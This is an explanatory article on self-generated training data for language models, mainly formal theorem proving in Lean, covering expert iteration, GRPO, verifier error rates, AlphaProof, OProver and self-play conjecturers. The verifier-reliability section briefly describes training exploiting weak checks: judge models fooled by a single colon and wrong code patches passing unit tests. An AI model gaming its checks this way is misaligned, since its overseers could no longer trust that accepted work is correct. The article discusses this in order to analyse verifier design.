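# Self-generated training data with and without a reliable verifier, from theorem proving to machine learning research

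## What is a self-training loop, and what does a verifier do in it?

Large language models learn first from text that people wrote. Developers then train them on narrower material, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, but human examples of this kind soon run short. One solution is to have the model write the examples itself. A self-training loop, often called a flywheel, is a cycle in which a model produces outputs, a verifier selects or scores them, and developers train the model on the selection. The verifier can be a program, an experiment, a person or another model.

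Formal theorem proving has the best verifier of any field that uses the loop. A program called a proof checker reads a proof written in a formal language such as Lean and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. Machine learning research mostly has no comparable verifier. Researchers judge a new training method by noisy experiments, guesses about how experiments would come out, and one another's opinions.

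### One theorem, 100 attempts

Take a theorem that a model can prove about three times in a hundred. One turn of the loop goes like this.

1. Sample. The model writes 100 separate attempts. They differ because a language model draws each next word at random, according to probabilities it has learned.
2. Check. The proof checker runs on all 100. It rejects 97 and accepts 3.
3. Select. The training program throws away the 97 and keeps the 3, perhaps dropping duplicates.
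4. Train. The program adjusts the model's parameters so that those 3 proofs become more probable answers to that theorem.

On the next turn, the model might prove the same theorem in ten of 100 attempts. It is more useful if a trick in one of the three proofs also applies to other theorems. The model may then prove a theorem that it previously failed in all 100 attempts, and the new proof becomes training data.

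No person wrote any of the 3 proofs, so the improvement comes from the verifier's check. Training on all 100 attempts would mostly teach the model to do what it already does, and many rounds of that tend to make a model worse (model collapse). The verifier picked out the 3 proofs, which are better than the model's usual output.

### Expert iteration

The four steps above describe expert iteration, in which a model repeatedly searches for solutions, keeps those that pass the verifier, and trains to imitate them. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced the method under that name for the board game Hex. Its "expert" was a slow search through possible moves, and its "apprentice" was a fast neural network that learned to copy the search. The improved network then guided the next search, which made the expert stronger.

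*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, the program that made the idea famous. AlphaZero started from random play, knew only the rules, and played both sides of each game. The rules served as the verifier by scoring the final position as a win, draw or loss. The network learned to predict that result and to imitate the moves its own search preferred. In chess, it passed Stockfish, a world-champion program, after four hours of training.

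Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, pointed out that in formal mathematics, as in Go, a program can determine whether an attempt succeeded. They trained a language model on proofs in Metamath, a formal language with a very small checker, had it search for new proofs, added those it found to the training data and trained it again. Two rounds raised the share of held-out theorems that their 700-million-parameter model could prove from 42.56% to 47.21%. Adding the new proofs alone raised it only to 43.15%. Most of the gain came from also training the model to predict which intermediate goals it would manage to prove, a task for which failed searches also provide useful data.

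*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up in Lean, gave clearer evidence for the loop itself. Over eight further rounds, the success rate of a single proof search on held-out theorems rose from 56.3% to 62.6%. With the same amount of computing, retraining between searches did much better than searching alone. Google DeepMind's later prover, AlphaProof, is part of the same line of work.

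The loop also works on ordinary language, with a weaker check. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked a model to reason its way to answers, kept the reasoning whenever the final answer matched the answer key, retrained the model on that reasoning, and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, their model scored 72.5%, about the same as a fine-tuned model thirty times its size (73.0%). But the check covers only the final answer, and each question has five options, so nonsensical reasoning followed by a random guess passes about one time in five.

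In *STaR*, as in every version of the loop, a problem with no successful attempts provides no training examples. Zelikman and colleagues got around this by showing the model the correct answer, asking for reasoning that leads to it, and then deleting the hint from the training example. This method requires problems whose answers are already known.

### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

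Expert iteration does not train on the 97 failures. Reinforcement learning also uses the failures, making attempts that score well more likely and the rest less likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training open language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Earlier practice scored each output with a reward model, a second network trained on human preferences. RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check that gives a fixed reward if the output is verifiably correct and zero otherwise.

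A raw score of one or zero does not say how far to move the model. Solving an easy problem is unremarkable, while solving a hard one is worth learning from, so the training program needs a baseline to compare each score with. An older and widely used algorithm, PPO, trains a separate network to estimate that baseline, often one as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the baseline is the group's own average. Each attempt then gets an "advantage":

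advantage = (its reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the running example, the average reward is 0.03 and the standard deviation is about 0.17. Each of the 3 passing proofs gets an advantage of about +5.7, and each of the 97 failures gets about −0.18. The update strongly raises the probability of each passing proof and slightly lowers the probability of each failure. If half the attempts had passed, the advantages would be +1 and −1. If all or none had passed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that problem.

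Group size therefore matters a good deal on hard problems. At a success rate of 3%, a group of 8 attempts contains no success 78% of the time, and a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, contains none about 14% of the time. Estimating advantages from a group avoids the need for the extra network, but Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that these estimates can be noisy and inaccurate.

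*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) tested both expert iteration and reinforcement learning on the same task with the same verifier. It trained a model to shorten Lean proofs, and Lean checked that each shortened proof still worked. In expert iteration, the model wrote 4 candidates per proof, and the training program kept the shortest valid one if it cut the length by at least a fifth. In reinforcement learning, the reward was the fraction of the proof removed. The average cuts in length on two standard sets of problems are shown below.

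| Training | miniF2F, one attempt | miniF2F, best of 32 | PutnamBench, one attempt | PutnamBench, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration, three rounds | 49.0% | 72.3% | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| Two rounds, then reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% | 14.9% | 21.1% |

Reinforcement learning does clearly better than expert iteration on a single attempt but worse on the best of 32. The comparison is not entirely fair, because reinforcement learning started after two rounds of expert iteration, but the pattern is common.

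### The average attempt and the best of k

The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass@1 is the model's average performance. For a graded score, such as proof length, the equivalent is the expected best score among k attempts.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the standard way to estimate pass@k from a larger batch of attempts, which is to calculate the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the batch include at least one success. With 3 passes in 100, pass@1 is 3%, pass@10 is 27% and pass@32 is 69%, so the same model can look very weak or fairly capable depending on k. Polu and Sutskever's prover proved 42.9% of theorems with 2 attempts each and 56.5% with 32, without any further training.

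The two measures can also move in opposite directions. For example, a model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time before training, then solve one 90% of the time and never solve the other after training. Its average would rise from 10% to 45%. But given 100 attempts at each problem, the old model would almost certainly solve both, while the new one could solve at most one.

Researchers disagree about whether RLVR does this in practice. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the answer its model gave most often but not its pass@k, as if training had only made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already find. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) analyses the question mathematically by treating a model as a mixture of strategies shared across problems. It proves that once the strategies have specialised, any update that raises pass@1 must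 lower the success rate on some problem. When the success rate falls on the hardest problems, the untrained model has a higher pass@k than the trained one at large k.

Other experiments found no such crossing. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a small model trained with GRPO beat its untrained version on five mathematics benchmarks at every k tested. It scored 42.55% against 19.24% at one attempt and 69.39% against 62.68% at 32. The lead shrank quickly, so a crossing might still appear beyond 32 attempts. *AuXSpec* (2026) gives stronger evidence against a crossing. Its trained model solved 96.3% of problems in writing formal specifications for programs at 256 attempts, against 85.7% for the model it started from. The crossing is therefore common but probably not inevitable, and a claim that a loop has made a model "better" means little without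 the k at which it was measured.

### Two ways for a verifier to be wrong

So far the checker has made no mistakes. Most verifiers do, in two directions, and two numbers describe them. The true-positive rate is the share of good outputs that the verifier accepts. The false-positive rate is the share of bad outputs that it accepts. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, subtract one from the other:

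J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

A perfect verifier has J = 1. At J = 0, the verifier accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information. Below zero, it accepts bad outputs more often than good ones. In this analysis, the sign of J determines whether training improves the model or ruins it.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A program that compared final answers with the answer key rejected 10.4% of correct solutions and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct solutions and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J is about 0.50.

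At those rates, the program accepts 2 or 3 of the 3 good attempts among the 100, and no bad ones. The language model also accepts 2 or 3 good attempts, but with about 33 bad ones, so more than nine tenths of the selected training data is wrong. This is still better than the raw attempts, 97% of which were wrong, as a positive J implies. But J doesn't distinguish between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. A verifier that rejected half of all good attempts and accepted no bad ones would also have a J of 0.50, and its selection would be small and entirely correct. When successes are rare, wrong acceptances damage the training set far more than wrong rejections, which only make it smaller.

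### What makes a verifier reliable

A low false-positive rate is therefore the most important property, but a rate measured once on a fixed set of outputs may not last. Training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier accepts, including outputs it accepts by mistake, so the verifier also has to be hard to game. Language models acting as judges are easy to game. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judges approved a response consisting of a single colon, and in which such tricks fooled one open model, Llama-3-70B, 80.6% of the time on average. Unit tests, which are small programs that check code, also miss errors. On 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, an automated attacker found a patch known to be incorrect that passed all the tests.

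The verifier's test must also match the real goal, and even a proof checker can fall short of this. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement captures the intended problem. People may also want more than correctness. Gu and colleagues describe a machine-written Lean proof of a 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problem that is 4,357 lines long, sixteen times the length of its counterpart in ordinary language. The prover's training had rewarded correctness but not readability.

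The table sets five verifiers against these properties. The entries are rough, and each row covers a wide range of cases.

| Verifier | Wrong acceptances | Cost and speed | Resistance to gaming | Agreement with the real goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Almost none, for the statement as written | Cheap; usually seconds to minutes | High; the loopholes are in the statement or the surrounding software | Exact if the formal statement is the right one |
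| Unit tests | Common where tests are sparse | Cheap; seconds to minutes | Moderate; code can satisfy the tests and still be wrong | Partial; tests cover only the cases somebody thought of |
| Experiment | Some; chance can make a useless change look good | Expensive; minutes to weeks of computing | Moderate; a change can suit the benchmark and little else | Good for the quantity measured, less so at larger scale |
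| Judge (a language model) | Frequent, and very uneven between models | Cheap; seconds | Low | Uncertain; style can pass for substance |
| Peer review | Some; reviewers often disagree | Very expensive; weeks to months | Moderate; good presentation can hide weak work | Close in aim, but rests on opinion |

A verifier's cost and speed limit where it can be used in a self-training loop. *DeepSeekMath* trained on about 144,000 questions with 64 attempts at each, so a single pass needs about nine million verdicts. A program that compares answers can easily produce that many. If each verdict took a one-hour experiment, the same pass would need about a thousand years of machine time.

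## How do checked proofs become training data?

Checking a proof is far quicker than finding one, so formal theorem proving can supply millions of verdicts on whether proofs are correct. Several leading provers write their proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. They draw on Mathlib, a community library of definitions and theorems that is more than a million lines long.

### What Lean's kernel checks

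*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof. It illustrates Lean with a very small theorem: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. Here is one way to state and prove it.

```
theorem and_flip (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
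```

The first line is the statement. P and Q stand for any two claims, h names the assumption that both hold, and Q ∧ P is the goal. The lines after `by` are tactics, small programs that work on the goal. `constructor` splits it into two goals, Q and P. `exact h.2` proves Q by supplying the second half of h, and `exact h.1` proves P with the first half. After each tactic, Lean displays the tactic state, a list of the current assumptions and the goals still to prove. The proof is finished when no goals remain.

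The tactics build a proof term, which is what Lean's kernel checks. Here the term is the pair ⟨h.2, h.1⟩. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly like "whole number" in other programming languages, and a proof as an object of that type. An object of type Q ∧ P is a proof of Q followed by a proof of P. The kernel checks that h.2 proves Q and h.1 proves P, and accepts the pair. It would reject ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ because the first half proves P where the statement requires Q.

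The kernel is a small program that checks a term the same way wherever it came from, so a wrong term fails whether a buggy tactic produced it or a neural network guessed every line. Length and elegance don't affect the result either. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search…* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares two machine proofs of a competition problem from 1984, both valid in Lean. The paper's prover, BFS-Prover-V2, solved it with a single tactic, while DeepSeek-Prover-V2 took more than 2,000 lines.

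Lean's checking leaves two gaps, because it lets an author skip a step with the placeholder `sorry` and declare new axioms. AlphaProof's training software used its own axioms for convenience. One of them lets Lean conclude any claim from that claim's negation. This helps the software switch from proving a statement to disproving it, but it also allows a proof of anything, including 0 = 1. To guard against this, AlphaProof's pipeline ends by rechecking every proof from scratch in the standard version of Lean and running a command to confirm that the proof uses only Lean's three usual axioms.

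### How AlphaProof searches for a proof

AlphaProof's neural network, which has 3 billion parameters, takes a tactic state and outputs a list of tactics to try and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search then tries the tactics in Lean. It drops those that fail, merges those that lead to the same state, and continues from the most promising states.

The program loses one point for each tactic, so short proofs score best. When a goal splits into several, only the longest branch counts. The proof above contains three tactics but scores −2, because it loses one point for `constructor` and only one for the two branches, which are each one tactic long. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule over adding up all the tactics because it encourages the program to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

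The search converts the estimated number of remaining steps into a score:

score = γ^(steps − 1)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1, so a goal one step from completion scores 1 and more distant goals score less. The search adds a bonus for tactics that the network rates highly but the search has seldom explored. When a goal has split into parts, the program uses 1 minus the score, so it tries the hardest part first. This order makes sense because every part needs a proof, so one impossible part makes work on the others useless.

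### Three stages of training

DeepMind first trained AlphaProof's network to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public code and mathematics and going through them roughly 50 times. DeepMind left all Lean code out of this stage.

The second stage introduced Lean. It used about 300,000 pairs of a tactic state and the tactic that a human author chose there, all from Mathlib. The small proof above would yield three such pairs. In the first, the state has h as an assumption and Q ∧ P as the goal, and the tactic is `constructor`. This stage was cheap, at about 10 TPU-days. (A TPU is Google's AI chip, and a TPU-day is one chip running for one day.)

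The third stage is the self-training loop. A chess program can generate all its experience by playing itself, because every game starts from the same position, but a prover needs a separate formal statement for each problem. People have written only a small fraction of mathematics in Lean, so DeepMind produced more problems through autoformalization, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into formal statements.

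The translator was a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro. Experts translated about 2,500 problems by hand and wrote out their reasoning for about 50 of them. Gemini then wrote similar explanations for the other problems, which gave about 7,000 training examples. The translator then had its own self-training loop, much like *STaR*. It repeatedly translated problems that experts had already translated, and a version of AlphaProof using little compute tried to prove that each new statement was equivalent to the expert's. Adding the translations that were proved equivalent brought the training set to about 70,000 examples.

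Over the whole project, the translator turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements. There are many more statements than problems because the team sampled several translations of each problem, and did so again as the translator improved. Translation took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the main loop that used the statements.

In the main loop, a program called the matchmaker picks a statement and randomly assigns a machine either to prove it or to disprove it by proving its negation. The matchmaker gives priority to new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It lowers the priority of statements that AlphaProof always solves or keeps failing on, and permanently drops those that AlphaProof has disproved. A statement's search budget grows after repeated failures, up to a cap. Each search ends in a proof, a disproof or a timeout. Only the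 proofs and disproofs are stored, and the network trains on batches drawn 90% from this store and 10% from Mathlib.

Hubert and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but it is very close to expert iteration because the network learns its tactics by imitating successful proofs. Failed attempts affect only which statements come up next and how long the search may run.

### What the loop achieved

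The main loop ran for about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days. By the end, AlphaProof had proved or disproved most of its training statements. Its solve rates on problems outside the training set were as follows.

| Average search per problem | miniF2F (high-school competitions) | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems | PutnamBench (undergraduate competition) |
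|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one TPU | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one TPU | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |

The Olympiad set has 258 problems and leaves out geometry, for which Mathlib lacked basic definitions. The Putnam set has 189 problems from even-numbered years. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a strong open system from 2025, solved 5.3% of these Putnam problems.

DeepMind removed close matches to test problems from the material it translated, but the pretraining text may have contained ordinary-language solutions to some of the older problems. The 2024 Olympiad is a cleaner test because DeepMind froze the system before the problems came out. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of extra training on variants of each.

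The loop also made the search much more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of the past Olympiad problems with 300 steps of tree search per problem. Earlier versions did not reach that rate even with vastly more search, at least at the budgets DeepMind tried. This suggests that training did more than help AlphaProof find proofs already within its reach more quickly.

### Why wrong translations still work

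A panel of about three Lean experts judged the translator's output correct on 60% of 50 Olympiad problems and 64% of 50 Putnam problems. Among the Olympiad problems, it got 81.3% right in algebra but only 33.3% in combinatorics. With only 50 problems in each set, the overall rates could easily be ten points off, and the translator probably did better on easier material. Even so, millions of the 80 million training statements must differ from the problems they were translated from.

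Translation errors hardly matter for training. Suppose the original problem is to show that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n, and the translator drops the brackets and writes n·n + 1. The new statement is false, since n = 2 gives 5, but it is still a precise mathematical statement. If AlphaProof finds a counterexample, the kernel accepts the disproof and the network gets a correct example of how to refute something. A different mistake might drop a condition and leave a statement that is true but harder to prove. Another might introduce two contradictory assumptions, from which anything follows in a line or two.

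Every resulting proof or disproof is correct mathematics, but faulty statements waste computing time and could also skew the training set. If thousands of statements had contradictory assumptions, the network would get plenty of practice at spotting contradictions and very little at algebra. The matchmaker limits both problems by dropping disproved statements and giving low priority to those that AlphaProof solves every time.

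The random choice between proving and disproving matters because a prover that could only prove would spend its whole budget on a false statement and learn nothing from it.

Translation errors are no longer tolerable when somebody wants the answer to the original problem, because Lean checks the proof and not the translation. Its false-positive rate is practically zero for the formal statement, but for the original problem the rate also depends on how often the translator is wrong. Multiple translations make this worse. If a problem has 80 formal versions, the first one solved will tend to be an easy one, and when a hard problem has an easy version, the reason is often a translation error. Counting the original problem as solved at that point would therefore select for bad translations.

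DeepMind avoided that risk at the 2024 Olympiad by having experts write the formal statements by hand. For the whole of the first day, the experts could not formalize one combinatorics problem. As a side experiment, the team ran the automatic translator, which correctly translated three of the five problems, the same three that AlphaProof went on to solve.

People also make mistakes when they translate problems into formal statements. The public version of miniF2F contained some false statements and some with contradictory assumptions, so DeepMind tested on a corrected version. DeepMind also found faulty statements in PutnamBench. When a test problem's assumptions contradict each other, a prover can get credit for it without doing any of the intended mathematics.

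Lean can help check a translation only when there is another formal statement to compare it with, as there was when DeepMind trained its translator. A new problem has no such statement, so a person has to read the formal version and decide whether it is right.

### BFS-Prover-V2

AlphaProof's training is beyond the budget of most academic groups, but open systems run similar loops at a smaller scale. BFS-Prover-V2, from ByteDance and two universities, also works one tactic at a time. Xin and colleagues prompted general-purpose language models to translate two public collections of competition mathematics into Lean, and gave the models Lean's error messages so they could fix their output. These translations, combined with statements from an earlier open project, gave about 3 million formal problems.

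Each round of the loop runs about 10 million tree searches, or roughly three per problem. The training program collects the tactics on successful proof paths, trains the model on them, and starts the next round with the improved model.

Xin and colleagues found that training on every successful tactic soon stopped helping, even though each one belonged to a valid proof. So they filtered the tactics by how likely the model was to generate them, and removed both extremes. The most likely tactics were obvious steps the model had already learned. The least likely were mostly clumsy, such as a powerful general tactic with a string of unnecessary arguments on a problem that needed something simple. The kernel accepts such steps, but training on them teaches the model to produce more of them. A proof checker therefore ensures that the examples are correct, but researchers still have to choose which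 correct examples to train on. The published benchmark comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, so how much it contributed to the gains is unknown.

On the miniF2F test set, the first BFS-Prover solved 73.0% of problems. The new version solved 82.4% with the same number of parameters, 7 billion, and 86.1% with 32 billion. The larger model also solved 41.4% of ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems, although its training problems came mainly from high-school competitions. All of these figures are cumulative over many runs, so they don't correspond to a fixed number of attempts.

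Xin and colleagues' headline figure for miniF2F is higher, at 95.1%, but it includes help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which broke hard theorems into intermediate steps for the prover. This planner did not go through the training loop, so the last nine points reflect a better way of using the prover rather than better training.

### OProver

BFS-Prover-V2 uses finished proofs only as training examples. *OProver* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses them to help the prover revise failed attempts. The prover writes a complete proof at once. If Lean rejects it, the prover tries again, given its last attempt, Lean's error messages and a handful of verified proofs of similar theorems. Those proofs come from a retrieval memory, a searchable store that grows as the prover succeeds.

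Each turn of the loop produces three kinds of material. New verified proofs go into the training corpus and the memory. Successive attempts at a proof become repair examples, with the earlier attempt and its error messages as input and the revision as the target. Theorems that the model proves only some of the time are used for reinforcement learning, where an attempt gets a reward of 0.8 if Lean accepts it, another 0.2 if it is also in the right format, and 0 if Lean rejects it.

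The corpus holds 1.77 million formal statements and 6.86 million verified proofs, almost four per statement. About 60% of the corpus is algebra, and three quarters is at high-school level or below. Only 280,000 examples show a repair, because most successful runs need none.

Scores rose with every round. With 32 tries per problem, the 8-billion-parameter version went from 79.5% on miniF2F before the loop to 86.2%, 87.0% and then 91.8% over three rounds. The 32-billion version went from 84.7% to 88.1% and then 93.3% over two rounds. Each round changed both the model and the memory, so these figures don't show how much each contributed. Ma and colleagues also tested the finished 32-billion model without its aids.

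| OProver-32B, 32 tries per problem | miniF2F | ProofNet | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| With error messages and retrieved proofs | 93.3% | 33.2% | 11.3% |
| Without error messages | 88.4% | 25.8% | 7.0% |
| Without error messages or retrieved proofs | 87.9% | 24.7% | 5.9% |

The memory seems to add about one point, and the error messages four to seven. But this comparison overstates the benefit of the error messages, because each of the 32 tries is a chain of several attempts with them and a single attempt without them. In a fairer test that fixes the total number of attempts, longer chains of repairs still beat fresh starts on four of five benchmarks, up to the maximum of 16 attempts per chain. On PutnamBench, where any one chain will probably fail, chains of 8 did better. Ma and colleagues measured the memory's contribution only with the error messages switched off, so its value in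 the full system could be larger or smaller than one point.

### Finding the proof first and formalizing it later

AlphaProof runs every tactic through Lean as it searches, and OProver sends each attempt to Lean before it writes the next. Some of the leading results of late 2026 went through Lean only after the solution was found. In September OpenAI released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an AI solution to a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as a written proof and a Lean version. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes OpenAI's timeline, in which its agents had their solution after about 88 hours and another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to translate it into Lean and verify it.

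The same happened with the local smoothing conjecture, a question from 1991 about how long waves can stay sharply focused. Yang (2026) reports in the DoNews article *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* that OpenAI's model found a proof on 18 October and that the Lean version was complete the next day. OpenAI announced the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, where it described its manuscripts as "raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding.

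This order of work requires a stronger kind of autoformalization, which translates whole proofs as well as statements. It became reliable only recently. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, reports that the machine translations of 26 mathematics textbooks that Meta published in May 2026 were full of errors. By early September, Anthropic's agents had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and about 13 million lines of code, and experts were satisfied with the result. In November the company reported doing it in 30 hours. Around the same time, the startup Axiom Math announced that it had formalized the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which is tens of thousands of pages long.

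Formalization still lags behind discovery. Only about a third of the hundreds of results OpenAI released on 6 October came with formal proofs. Some results are only partly formal. In December OpenAI released six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which rules out spaces that have the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted a proof that one such space exists, which is enough to refute the conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the papers go further and claim there are infinitely many. Readers have to compare the formal statement with the claims in the text. Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) also stresses this for another OpenAI result.

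It is unclear whether laboratories train new models on proofs of this kind. In its 6 October announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised to publish more Lean versions as it obtained them, but did not mention training on them. This omission is weak evidence either way, since AI companies seldom describe their training data in detail, and it has no bearing on other laboratories. A dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof raised the subject of training data, but it concerned drafts that a rival team had typed into OpenAI's products. OpenAI said that its researchers and agents had not seen the team's unpublished work. It could not rule out that anonymized data from the team's use of those products had helped improve its models, as The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports.

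If a laboratory did train on these proofs, the Lean code would be as safe to train on as AlphaProof's. The original argument in ordinary language would be riskier, because an agent that translates a proof can also repair it. Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers while formalizing the classification of finite simple groups. All of them were minor and correctable, and Lean accepted the finished proof. But Lean checked only the repaired version, so a model trained on the original text would learn the errors too.

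Failures would also be harder to interpret. When AlphaProof's search runs out of time, the training program discards the attempt. When an agent fails to formalize a written proof, the proof may be wrong, or it may be correct but too difficult for the agent to translate. A training loop that treated every such failure as a wrong proof would discard correct proofs, probably the most unfamiliar ones first, since those have the least in Mathlib to build on.

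## What limits the loop when the checker makes no mistakes?

Lean's kernel keeps wrong proofs out of the training data, but a self-training loop also needs a steady supply of new proofs that the model can learn from. That supply shrinks as the model improves.

### Why expert iteration slows down

After a few rounds, a prover solves some of its training theorems nearly every time. It learns little from more proofs of these, because it already gives them a high probability. It never solves some of the others, so it has no proofs of them to imitate. It learns mostly from theorems it proves occasionally, and after each round it always proves some of these. A prover trained with GRPO also learns nothing from theorems it always proves or never proves.

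The later rounds can waste most of their computing. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) used over 20,000 CPU-days to search for proofs in Lean-Workbook-Plus, a large collection of machine-translated problems, and proved or disproved only 17% of them. *STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) reports that 98.5% of the computing in that search produced no proof. Dong and Ma had the same problem with Isabelle, another formal language. When their prover had solved about 11.4% of a similar collection, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining statements were correct, or about one in 19,000. At that rate, 64 attempts at a theorem have about a one in 300 chance of including a proof, and an even chance takes about 13,000 attempts. These figures are averages, and some of the statements probably have no proof because they were mistranslated.

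In *OptProver*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) adapted the 7-billion-parameter version of BFS-Prover-V2 to optimization, the mathematics of finding the best value of a function. On a benchmark of 400 undergraduate problems, the first round of expert iteration brought by far the largest gain, and each later round added less.

| Model | One attempt | 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| BFS-Prover-V2, before the loop | 13.25% | 32.00% |
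| After two rounds of expert iteration | 28.75% | 50.00% |
| After further training to avoid unhelpful steps | 37.75% | 55.25% |

Part of the first jump probably comes from the change of subject, because the prover's earlier training included little optimization. The later slowdown fits the explanation above that the first rounds solve the easy and moderate problems and leave the hard ones.

The last row of the table addresses a different weakness, that a valid step can be useless. Suppose the goal is to show that u·log(u/v) − u + v is never negative when u and v are positive. One valid tactic separates the final v from the rest. Proving that v is positive is easy, but the rest can be negative (at u = 1 and v = 2 it is about −1.7), so the proof can't be finished. Lean still accepts the step. Li and colleagues therefore trained the prover to prefer the tactics on successful paths over alternatives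 that were invalid or that used up the search budget without finding a proof.

Verified data can also contain misleading patterns. *LEANPOLISH* (Bourigault, 2026) describes one that came from a program that shortens Lean proofs by trying a fixed list of tactics in order and stopping at the first that works. A model trained on the program's records picked the successful tactic every time, but so did a rule that ignored the theorem and chose whichever recorded tactic came last on the list, because every recorded failure came before the success. When the program tried the whole list each time, this shortcut disappeared, and a trained model picked the best tactic in 70.1% of new cases. All the recorded edits were correct in both versions of the data.

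### A second model that writes the problems

When a prover runs out of theorems of the right difficulty, a model can write more. Dong and Ma's Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) trains one language model for two roles. As the conjecturer, it receives a theorem it has already proved and a lemma (a smaller result) used in the proof, and writes a related statement. As the prover, it splits its computing equally between these conjectures and the unsolved theorems in the original collection, and Lean checks every attempt.

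The prover learns by expert iteration, leaving out proofs of statements that it solves at least half the time. The conjecturer learns to imitate those of its own conjectures that meet three conditions:

- The prover succeeds at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. With 32 attempts, that means between one and eight proofs.
- The proof uses the lemma that the conjecturer started from, which keeps the new statement related to the old one.
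- The statement isn't too long for its proof. The training program divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement and drops the lowest fifth, to discourage needlessly complicated statements.

The first condition rules out false conjectures, because they have no proof. It also raises the difficulty over time, because as the prover improves, it solves the old conjectures too often for them to qualify, and the conjecturer has to write harder ones.

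In the main run, STP wrote 3.6 million conjectures and attempted 241 million proofs. It proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, compared with 13.2% for the best earlier system trained by expert iteration. The two systems started from different models, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but STP also improved faster than expert iteration when Dong and Ma started both from the same partly trained models. The prover solved at least 47% of the conjectures, which gave it far more successes to learn from than the 131 successes it got from 2.5 million attempts at the unsolved theorems. *Propose, Solve, Verify* applies a similar design to programs that come with machine-checked proofs of correctness.

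### What goes wrong with the conjecturer

Lean can confirm that a conjecture has a proof, but it can't check whether the conjecture is useful to train on. If the reward depends only on each conjecture's difficulty, the conjecturer can score well by repeating one kind of statement. In STP, Dong and Ma tried to prevent this by weighting the selected conjectures so that, as a group, they resembled the unproved theorems in the original collection, which mixes algebra, number theory and other topics. Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *LeanConjecturer*, still list concentration on a few topics as a weakness of STP.

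Repetition is common even when no reward encourages it. Onda and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3 model to write new theorems in the style of 40 Mathlib files. It produced 12,289, of which 10,950 were valid Lean statements. Only 4,130 of those were new, meaning they did not follow immediately from a theorem in Mathlib or an earlier conjecture. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports a more extreme case from a trained conjecturer. In the 39th round, 77.5% of the conjectures that qualified were the starting theorem with different names or spacing, and 92.2% were near-copies. Proofs of these would all be correct, but the prover would learn almost nothing new from them.

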